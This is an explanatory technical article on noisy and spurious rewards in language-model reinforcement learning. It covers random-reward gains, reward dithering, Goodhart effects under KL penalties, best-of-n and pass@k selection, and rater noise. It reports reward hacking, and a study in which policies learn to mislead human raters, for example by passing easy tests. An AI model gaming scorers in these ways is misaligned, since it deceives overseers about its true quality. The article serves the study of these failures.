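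The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping bias as the explanation and state that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability. The conference version recommends training on such rewards as a control, to show how much of a gain depends on the reward's content.

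The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Shao and colleagues found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to its prompt that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its initial accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of improved reasoning should at least require a higher score than the model achieves with ordinary prompting, and they include Shao and colleagues' paper among those they criticise. The 21.4-point gain is measured from the baseline for one prompt, and is larger than the gain over the best score the untrained model could reach.

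### Flat results with unbiased estimators

Oertell and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the MATH dataset using random rewards. REBEL and the leave-one-out method kept the model's performance flat, while PPO and GRPO changed it considerably. GRPO raised performance with one random seed and lowered it with another. When the rewards were correct, REBEL and the leave-one-out method both improved performance.

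For each pair of outputs, REBEL adjusts the policy so that the change in the log-ratio of their probabilities matches a step size times the difference in their rewards. It minimises the squared mismatch. The best fit to a noisy target is then the target's average, so zero-mean noise cancels out over many pairs, as it does in the leave-one-out method.

Oertell and colleagues also ran a test without language or mathematics, in which a policy chose between two actions with equal expected rewards. Training with REINFORCE produced no preference between them, but training with GRPO shifted the policy towards the action that had been more likely at the start. This is good evidence that GRPO itself can push a policy towards an action that the rewards don't favour.

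The language-model runs are weaker evidence for a consistent bias. If clipping always strengthened the same habits, most runs of the same model should have changed its performance in the same direction. Two seeds gave opposite results, which suggests that random drift was at least as strong as any bias.

Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues also used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate, half their batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. A small learning rate can hide drift, so the flat curves do not prove that an unbiased method would stay flat under Shao and colleagues' settings. But PPO and GRPO did change the model in the same comparison, so small steps probably do not explain the whole difference.

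### Memorised benchmark problems

Wu and colleagues propose that random rewards help Qwen recall answers it saw during pretraining. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text and answered only 2% correctly.

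They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Each set contained 1,000 expressions with a fixed number of steps. They trained Qwen on 700 of these and tested it on the other 300. Because the answers had many decimal places, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Training on it steadily improved the model, until its typical reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model on problems with five or ten steps.

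The completion test shows that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, so a higher MATH-500 score is poor evidence of better reasoning. The arithmetic test is less decisive about the cause. Long decimal calculations are not only new to the model but also a different kind of problem from competition questions, and a habit that helps on one kind, such as writing code, may not help on the other. Wu and colleagues also report that Qwen's token probabilities on the ten-step problems were typically around 0.5, where their version of the clipping argument predicts little effect. The lack of improvement therefore fits both explanations.

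The two explanations are compatible, and Wu and colleagues combine them. Clipping bias would explain why the policy moves towards likely tokens, and memorisation would explain why those tokens often lead to the listed answer. Wu and colleagues add that the untrained model does much better without the chat format used in training, and that much of the apparent gain from training therefore comes from getting used to that format.

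*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that particular layers of the network cause the model to switch from reasoning to memorised answers. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes much of what the tests are supposed to show, because a model can also start answering a question correctly by changing its format or method.

### Gains without clipping

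Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) dispute both explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with most of the same settings as Shao and colleagues. Runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, while clipping could make performance decline. With stricter clipping limits, some runs failed to improve and the successful ones reached about 70%.

Clipping consistently affected the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability across actions. A policy that chooses between two actions equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that chooses the same action 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. Entropy fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones, although accuracy could improve in both.

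Chen and colleagues derive part of this pattern for a choice between two actions. Without clipping, small random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely action has a probability below about 82%, and raise it if the probability is higher. Clipping also pushes entropy down, because it limits how far updates can spread probability to other outputs. Lower entropy improves the policy's answers only if the policy concentrates on correct ones.

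They also argue that clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens during Qwen's training. For typical settings, they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That comparison is not conclusive, because it uses average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is equally likely to push either way, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The total effect of a bias that always pushed the same way would grow in proportion to the number of updates, so even a bias one-seventeenth the size would match the unclipped part after about 300 updates. The experiments without clipping are better evidence that clipping is not necessary for the gains.

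R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, also improved, rising from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping. Around step 150, its gradients became extremely large and its accuracy collapsed. With clipping, it improved without collapsing. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved steadily at first on AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much when trained on those harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less on MATH-500 than the 7B model.

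Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit more, and that contamination cannot explain the effect. The first conclusion fits *Mirage or Method?*, which finds that surprising results like these depend on how well the pretrained model can already solve the task within several attempts. The second conclusion is less secure, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen and their paper describes the distilled Llama model inconsistently, once as part of an uncontaminated family and once as having a base model and a teacher that both show contamination on MATH-500.

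To explain why strong models benefit, Chen and colleagues calculate how much credit random marks take away from correct answers. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct. With accurate marks, the differences between the correct answers' rewards and the group mean add up to 4. With coin flips, this sum averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. If 14 answers are correct, the sum is 1.75 with accurate marks and still averages zero with coin flips, with a standard deviation of about 0.66.

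Random marks therefore disturb a strong model less, which fits its smoother training curves and explains why it might not get worse. But the average credit for correct answers is zero in both cases, so the calculation doesn't explain why a strong model's accuracy should rise.

The studies disagree about unclipped training, which may be partly due to the prompts. Chen and colleagues say that Shao and colleagues left out the instruction to put the final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's official system prompt, which they say contains that instruction. Chance is another likely cause, since both groups saw large differences between runs with the same settings. Determining whether clipping changes the average result would require many runs per setting, starting from the best available prompt.

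### Why coin flips cannot be exploited

None of the gains from coin-flip rewards are exploitation, because the expected mark is one half whatever the policy writes. If MATH-500 answers were also marked by coin flip, the average error (the mark minus the true score) would fall from about zero at the initial accuracy of 49.4% to −0.21 at 70.8%, because more correct answers would receive zeros.

A model that has memorised answers scores higher on a benchmark than its reasoning deserves, because the benchmark does not distinguish recalled answers from reasoned ones. But the benchmark played no part in the updates, so the policy has not learned to gain from errors in its training reward.

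Random rewards are still risky for a developer who treats the benchmark score as proof that the reward works. A faulty reward may appear successful because the training algorithm, or chance, has moved the model towards a useful habit. The same reward may reinforce a harmful habit in another model.

### Adding noise on purpose

When every output in a group gets the same mark, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Noise can relieve this limitation. With marks of 0 and 1, uniform marks are common on very hard and very easy problems. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 contain no correct answer.

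*ReDit* (Wei, Yu et al., 2025) adds a small random number to each reward before computing the advantages, a technique called reward dithering. The noise is either uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.03. It has little effect in a group whose rewards already differ. If the original rewards are all equal, though, the noise is the only thing that separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the resulting advantages as large as those in other groups.

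These enlarged advantages average zero for every output, so they carry no information about which answers are better. They still change the policy at random, which may make a rare correct answer more likely. Once a group contains a correct answer, the real reward can reinforce it. But the random changes may equally make correct answers less likely, so they help only if accurate rewards in other groups correct the harmful changes.

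Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without dithering. Normally distributed noise raised final accuracy from 48.0% to 52.6% on MATH and from 89.1% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across their tests, including some on Llama and Mistral models, 1,000 steps with dithering matched or beat 9,000 steps without it. Noise ten times as large could hide the real reward and reduce accuracy, and noise a fifth as large had little benefit.

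Another test replaced the discrete rewards with continuous scores from a reward model. Dithering then had no visible effect, which supports the idea that it helps by breaking ties. Dithering also improved Dr. GRPO on GSM8K from 86.1% to 87.7%. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so scaling up the noise cannot be the whole explanation.

Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for dithering. They prove that the noise leaves the plain policy gradient unbiased, but the proof does not cover GRPO's division or clipping. They also cite a theorem by Razin and colleagues, which shows that the minimum time needed for improvement is lower when rewards vary more between outputs. That theorem concerns differences between the outputs themselves, whereas dithering draws new noise each time and leaves every output's expected reward unchanged. A lower minimum also does not guarantee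 faster learning, so the case for dithering rests mainly on the experiments.

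## What happens when the highest noisy score is selected

Developers often sample several outputs from a model for one prompt, score them and keep only the highest-scoring one. This method, called *best-of-n sampling*, can supply an answer for a user or an example for further training. Like clipping and dividing by the standard deviation, selecting the highest score is a nonlinear step, and it favours outputs that the scorer happened to overrate.

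### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decisions in which someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

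Real differences between the options reduce the effect. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05. The option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second.

The same calculation also works when the true values vary at random. Suppose a policy writes 16 essays on tides. Each essay's true value V and error X are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and its score is U = V + X. The variances add, so U has variance 2 and standard deviation about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

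V and X have the same distribution and contribute equally to U, so each accounts for half of any given score on average. The winning essay therefore has an average true value of 1.25 and an average error of 1.25. For normal distributions with other variances, the rule is

E[V | U] = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winner would score 3.95 on average and deserve only 0.79.

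Selection still helps in this example. An average essay is worth 0, the winner of 16 is worth 1.25, and the winner of 1,000 would be worth 2.29. With perfect marks, the winner of 16 would be worth 1.77, so the noise lowers the winner's value by about half a point. The larger problem is that a developer who trusts the score believes the winner of 16 is worth 2.5.

Marking the winner again gives an honest average of 1.25 if the noise is redrawn, but 2.5 once more if the error is fixed.

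Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which adjust each estimate according to how uncertain it is. In the example, this means halving every score, which doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. An essay that scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected true value of 1, while one that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 has an expected true value of 0.6. Selecting the highest raw score would pick the second essay, so it favours options with unreliable scores.

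### Errors with heavier tails

When the true values and errors are both normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. This can fail when large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the true values are still standard normal, but each error has a random sign and a size that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. These errors have a variance of 3. The table compares them with normal errors of the same variance.

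| Essays scoring above | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.15 |

At a threshold of 3, the heavy-tailed scorer is the better one. But as the threshold rises, the essays it selects get worse, until they are hardly better than average. This is because an extremely high score from this scorer most likely comes from one enormous error on an essay whose true value is near average, whereas with normal errors it most likely comes from a high true value and a high error together.

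Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both patterns in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that errors and true values are independent, and study the average true value of outputs that score above a threshold. If the tail of the errors is sufficiently regular and much heavier than that of the true values, this average falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the errors' tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, in a regular way, and true values have no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

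The second result requires errors to be independent of true values. Light tails and an average error of zero at every true value are not enough. In a counterexample from the same paper, true values are standard normal, and only mediocre outputs, with true values between −1 and 1, have noisy scores. Their errors are normal with a variance of 4, and every other output's score equals its true value. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true value as 0. The correct limit is 1, because outputs at the top of the noisy range need smaller errors to reach a very high score. With either limit, stricter selection stops finding better outputs.

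### What a KL penalty can prevent

The penalty that RLHF usually includes for moving away from the starting policy is based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y from the new policy π, where π₀ is the starting policy. Training then aims to maximise

E[U] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a policy close to its starting point will mostly produce outputs that the reward model can judge correctly.

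Kwa and colleagues show that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy may not limit its average score. This happens when the starting policy's scores have a finite average but are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In that case, for any score level and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average score above that level and a KL divergence below that limit.

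Making extreme scores slightly more common produces such a policy. With the heavy-tailed errors from the table, about one essay in two billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such essays 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.16. If the threshold is instead a million and the policy writes those essays 0.001% of the time, the average still rises by at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If scores were standard normal, gaining 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

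If true values are light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the starting policy approaches zero must have an average true value that approaches the starting policy's. The score can therefore grow without limit while the quality of the essays stays the same. This part of the argument doesn't assume independence, but it does require the errors to be fixed, because redrawn, zero-mean noise leaves expected scores unchanged.

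Reassuringly, the paper also proves that the best policy's expected true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if errors and true values are independent and light-tailed, true values have no upper limit, and the scores have a continuous distribution. The best policy multiplies the probability of each output by e^(U/β), up to a constant. In the normal example, where V and X are both standard normal, this raises the average score to 2/β, of which 1/β is true value and 1/β is error.

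The theorem's conditions, as stated, are slightly too weak. The paper's definition of light tails includes exponential tails, but if the errors have exponential tails, the objective becomes infinite once β is small enough, and there is no best policy. The conclusion requires tails that shrink faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.

A KL penalty therefore limits the damage when large errors are rare enough, but the result guarantees improvement only when errors are also unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are probably not independent in practice. But even if a bad policy exists, training may not find it. They expect that ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, so the true value could still rise.

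Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading system trained on clipped profits would be penalized no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails, using one model based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked approximately normal for random text under the Pythia model and for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model under Starling. Starling's scores for 30,000 random texts were harder to classify. The team also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would gain less than 0.03 points.

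These tests are mildly reassuring about the two models, but they measured total scores rather than errors, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Light tails also do not explain why other researchers have seen true quality fall during training on reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in those cases the errors depended on quality, so outputs with very favourable errors were also bad.

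### Best-of-n with an imperfect scorer

Best-of-n sampling limits the policy's movement in another way. It makes any output at most n times as likely as before, because n samples give n chances to produce it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) calculate how much error selection can introduce. They write ε² for the scorer's mean squared error on outputs from the starting policy.

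Selecting the highest-scoring of n samples makes no output more than n times as likely. If the scorer's typical (root-mean-square) error is ε before selection, the mean squared error on selected outputs is therefore at most nε², and the typical error is at most √n × ε. For a scorer with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.4 with 16 samples. With 100 samples it is 1, the full width of the scale, so it places no useful limit on the error.

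Their full result compares the selected output with that of a better policy. The shortfall in true reward is at most, up to constant factors,

R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √n × ε,

where R is the largest possible reward and C measures how rarely the starting policy writes what the better policy would write. More samples reduce the first term, because a good output is more likely to be among them, but they increase the second.

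Huang and colleagues also prove that the shortfall can be as large as the second term implies. For any sufficiently large n, there are cases in which it is about √n × ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose the scorer is right about 99.9% of what the policy writes, but once in every 1,000 attempts the policy writes a worthless essay that the scorer always gives the highest mark. The developer selects this essay 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000, so the scorer becomes useless when n is large enough.

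When the errors are independent and normal, by contrast, the true value of the highest-scoring candidate keeps rising with n. The bounds describe what could happen with a scorer that has a given average error, but a developer cannot tell from average error alone which case applies.

With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. The best possible method achieves ε, which is smaller when ε is below 1. Best-of-n matches it only if the starting policy gives reasonable probability to every output the better policy would write. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative in which an output's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so the policy spreads its choices over many high-scoring outputs. With this method, extra samples cannot push performance below a fixed guarantee. On GSM8K with an open reward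 model, best-of-n accuracy first rose and then fell as n grew, while the alternative did not show this decline.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the winner's true reward can change as n grows: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. It rises and then falls if, for example, an essay's true reward equals the fraction of essays that score below it, except that the top-scoring 5% have a true reward of zero. The winner's average true reward is then 0.45 with one sample, 0.62 with four and 0.39 with 16.

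The claim that these four patterns are the only ones for any bounded true reward is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for essays ranked between the 50th and 70th percentiles by score and for the top one in 100,000, and 0 for all others. The average true reward of the highest-scoring essay rises from 0.20 with one sample to 0.24 with two, falls to 0.03 with ten, and rises to 0.63 with 100,000. The claim holds for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises.

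HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the turning point using a set of outputs with both scores and true rewards. A developer can then stop at that n or choose among the samples at random, favoring those with higher scores. In a simulation with 60,000 texts, the scorer was inaccurate only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, well-tuned random choice achieved about 10% more true reward than taking the top score. Khalaf and colleagues also saw true reward rise and then fall with trained reward models, including some trained on noisy labels.

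### Overestimation in Q-learning

Selection can also happen inside the learning algorithm, where it distorts the estimates that later updates depend on. *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new situation s′, it moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

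where the maximum runs over the actions available in s′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The maximum over noisy estimates is too high on average, for the same reason that the winning essay's score is.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much the highest score overestimates an action's value when n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. The average overestimate is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), or about 0.067 for five actions and ε = 0.1. The bias is smaller when one action is clearly best, so they expected it to matter more in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games, where few are.

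The bias also builds up, because each inflated estimate becomes part of the target for an earlier one. If every situation adds an error of 0.067 and γ is 0.95, the estimates settle about 1.27 too high, or 19 times that error. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to reach a goal worth 1 point. With one type of network, the estimated values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the total reward could not exceed 1. Even with the most successful method, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher.

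Their errors came from the network's imperfect approximation of the values. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) showed that noise in the rewards has the same effect, even without a network. In its roulette test, the player could make any of 170 bets or walk away. Nearly every $1 bet lost 5.3 cents on average, so walking away was the best choice. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, still far more than the value of walking away.

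Double Q-learning keeps two tables of value estimates and updates them with different experiences. To update the first table, it picks the action with the highest value in that table but uses the second table's value for that action. Any overestimate that made the action rank highest in the first table is unrelated to the action's error in the second, so it does not inflate the result. The tables regularly swap roles.

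The method can also underestimate values. If the first table picks an action that is not the best, the second gives a fair estimate of that action's value, which is lower than the best action's value. Van Hasselt proved that the method still converges to the correct values under standard conditions, including unlimited experience. In roulette, it corrected the inflated values much faster than Q-learning. In a small grid world where each move earned −12 or +10 at random, it found clearly better policies than Q-learning, although its estimate for the starting position was not much more accurate after 10,000 steps.

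*Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many algorithms of this kind. The roulette player's observed winnings fall along with the true ones, and only the learner's forecast is too high, so overestimation is not exploitation in the sense used here. REINFORCE and GRPO do not have this bias because they do not take a maximum over estimated action values.

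### Training for the best of several samples

A developer can reintroduce selection of the highest score by changing the training objective. If users will see only the best of k outputs, it seems sensible to train the policy to maximize the highest score among k samples instead of the average score. When scores are 0 or 1, this objective is called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples passes.

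Suppose action A always scores 0.6, its true reward, while action B has a true reward of 0.5 but scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently each time. The noise averages zero, so training on the average score favours A. The best of four A scores is still 0.6, but the best of four B scores is 1 unless all four are 0, so it averages 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. Training to maximise the best of four scores therefore favours B, even though its true reward is lower.

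If the policy chooses B with probability q, its expected best mark is

1 − 0.4(1 − q/2)⁴ − 0.6(q/2)⁴.

The first power term is the chance that no sample scores 1, which lowers the best score by 0.4. The second is the chance that all four samples are B and score 0, which lowers it by another 0.6. The expression is highest at about q = 0.93, so the ideal policy under this objective still chooses A 7% of the time to guard against all four samples scoring 0. Even with only two samples, the best q is 0.8.

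The policy is exploiting redrawn noise. Moving from A to B raises the selected output's score from 0.6 to 0.94 but lowers its true reward from 0.6 to 0.5. The average error of a single B score is still zero, but the average error of a selected B score is 0.44. The earlier proof that zero-mean noise is harmless does not apply, because the highest of several scores is not a linear function of them.

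Training on selected outputs has a similar effect, even without an explicit best-of-k objective. Suppose the policy starts by choosing A and B equally often. In each round, the developer samples outputs in groups of four, keeps the highest-scoring output from each group and trains the policy to imitate the outputs kept. B makes up 69% of the outputs after the first round, 83% after the second and 91% after the third.

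A preference for variance is sometimes what the developer wants. If B is a risky proof strategy that succeeds half the time, and the marks are accurate, four attempts produce at least one valid proof 94% of the time. But the objective would reward B just as much if the scorer marked its proofs by flipping a coin. If a checker accepts each wrong answer at random with 10% probability, a policy that writes only wrong answers has about an 81% chance of passing at least once in 16 attempts.

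If the noise is redrawn each time an output is marked, the principle behind double Q-learning can correct the problem. One set of marks determines which of the four outputs is chosen, and a new mark for that output becomes the policy's reward. The reward then averages 0.5 for the selected B output and 0.6 for the selected A output, so training favours A again. If the error is fixed, the new mark repeats the old one, and B keeps its undeserved advantage.

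## How noisy human judgements are, and which errors a policy can learn

Human raters often disagree, so some of their errors average out. But raters also share habits and blind spots, which a policy can learn to exploit.

### Agreement between raters

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters who compared outputs for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. A separate group, whose judgements OpenAI did not use for training, agreed about 77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time on comparisons between chatbot replies.

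Raters can disagree for different reasons and still have the same agreement rate. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and each rater independently gets 16% of them wrong. Two raters then agree 73% of the time. The rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes but 84% of raters always preferred short replies and the rest always preferred long ones. It would also be 73% if all raters agreed on 46% of the comparisons and each chose at random on the others.

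Agreement rates also miss the errors that raters share. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked ten computing and engineering students to judge whether programs were correct. The students' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the right answers. If the students had shared only an ability to recognise correct programs, the correlation between two of them would have been about 0.24, the square of 0.49. Whether a program passed its two easiest tests accounts for much of the agreement. It correlated with the students' judgements at 0.59, more strongly than actual correctness did, and a policy can learn to pass easy tests.

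### What an estimated noise rate measures

More recent figures cover several public datasets, but they measure something different. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels with the software Cleanlab, which flags a label if a classifier confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Who made the judgements | Labels flagged |
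|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These rates measure how often the labels disagree with a classifier, not how often people disagree with one another. A weak classifier may flag many correct labels, and even a good one may miss errors that most raters share, because it learns to predict them. If nearly every rater preferred ornate essays, the classifier would predict that ornate essays win, and the estimated noise rate could be close to zero. The classifier might even flag the label of a rater who chose a better, plainer essay.

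The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of compared chatbot replies, may not reflect only rater mistakes. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from labels on single replies, but HH-RLHF contains pairs. Their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the public training set, which suggests that they labelled every preferred reply as good and every rejected reply as bad. An excellent reply that narrowly lost to a better one would then count as bad, and Cleanlab could flag that label even though the rater made no mistake. Their main tests don't check the 39% estimate, because those tests used three datasets with low estimated error rates, treated the original labels as correct and flipped some of them on purpose.

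Even when raters really disagree, none of them need be mistaken. Experienced cooks may want a brief recipe and beginners a detailed one. If 60% of the raters are experienced, the brief recipe wins most comparisons, and a noise estimate may count the beginners' votes as errors. Deleting those votes would make the dataset more consistent, but a policy trained on it would serve beginners worse. Showing each rater some pairs twice would help to separate random errors from lasting disagreements. A rater who changes her mind is adding noise that is redrawn with each judgement, while one who keeps disagreeing with the others probably has different values or a fixed bias.

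### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which treats each choice as random but more likely to favour the better output. If outputs A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), a rater chooses A with probability

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

How often raters choose one essay over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The plain essay on tides deserves 6 points and the ornate one 5, so raters choose the plain one 73% of the time. With a gap of two points, they would choose it 88% of the time. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that multiplies the gap by a constant, which is larger when raters choose more consistently.

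In this model, how often raters disagree shows how much better one essay is than another. If they always chose the better essay, comparisons would show only which one was better. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that, when raters see everything and follow the model, unlimited comparisons determine every output's total reward up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

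But the model assumes that all raters use the same scale. If 73% of raters firmly prefer plain essays and 27% firmly prefer ornate ones, the votes look the same as those of a uniform group with a mild preference for plain essays. The fitted score then reflects a mild preference that none of these raters has.

If uniform random errors flip each label with probability ε, raters appear to choose A with probability ε + (1 − 2ε) × P(A over B). Flipping a fifth of the labels reduces the plain essay's share from 73% to 64%, and its apparent lead from 1 point to 0.57. At that error rate, the apparent lead can't exceed 1.39 points, however large the true gap. The better essay still wins most comparisons, so these errors shrink the differences between essays but don't reverse them.

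### Errors that depend on the content

Real raters are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs of outputs than on others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) replaces the constant flip rate with one that depends on the pair. For example, raters may confuse clips of two similar robot movements, or overlook a small ball that one robot was supposed to kick.

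Content-dependent errors were tested on simulated walking and running robots by flipping 10% to 40% of the labels from scripted raters, whose correct answers were known. RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong labels, did much worse under some of these errors, and a method with no filter often outperformed it. Filters designed for uniform errors can fail because content-dependent errors resemble real preferences.

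Content-dependent errors were more harmful than uniform ones only in some cases. When the flips depended on how forcefully the robot moved its joints, they did less damage than uniform flips on one robot, more on another at high error rates, and more on a third only at the lowest rate. Li and colleagues' formula for these flips may explain the lack of a pattern. The flip probability depends on which clip comes first, so swapping the clips turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. If the order is random, the errors do not consistently favour forceful movements, so the policy has little to exploit.

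Errors that consistently favour one feature are more dangerous. Suppose some raters always choose the ornate essay, while the others follow the Bradley–Terry model. If these raters make up 20% of the pool, the plain essay still wins 58% of comparisons. At 32%, it narrowly loses its majority. If the plain essay were better by only 0.2 points, 10% of raters always choosing the ornate one would make it lose. A small, consistent bias can therefore decide comparisons between outputs of similar quality, even when raters reliably recognise large differences.

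### The dispute over predictable errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers such biases a fundamental obstacle to training safe AI on human feedback. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict ratings accurately must also learn these errors, and maximising the predicted ratings then leads to outputs that people overrate. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

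Neural networks can learn well from very bad labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 by pure chance, but the best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

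Learning took more data when the labels were noisier. With 10 random labels for each correct one, a network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. With 50 random labels for each correct one, it needed 10,000 correct labels, which brought the total to 510,000.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, explain why a network can learn the correct categories from noisy labels. Suppose there are K categories, every label has the same probability of being wrong, and all wrong categories are equally likely. If the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, the correct category is still the most common label. A network that learns the label frequencies accurately therefore makes the same best guess as one trained on clean labels. The limit is 90% for ten categories and 50% for a choice between two outputs.

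The guarantee weakens when error rates differ between categories. According to the formula that Priebe and colleagues cite, error rates of 10% and 40% in two categories can raise the classifier's error to as much as four times the lowest possible. They leave errors that depend on the individual example to future work.

Both sides of the dispute depend on whether the correct label is the most common one for every kind of input the network can distinguish. Rolnick and colleagues tested errors that favoured particular wrong digits, using 20 noisy labels for each correct one. The networks remained accurate as long as the correct digit was slightly more common than any wrong digit, but accuracy dropped when the most common wrong digit became as common as the correct one. If a wrong digit is the most common label, a network that predicts the most common label will give the wrong answer.

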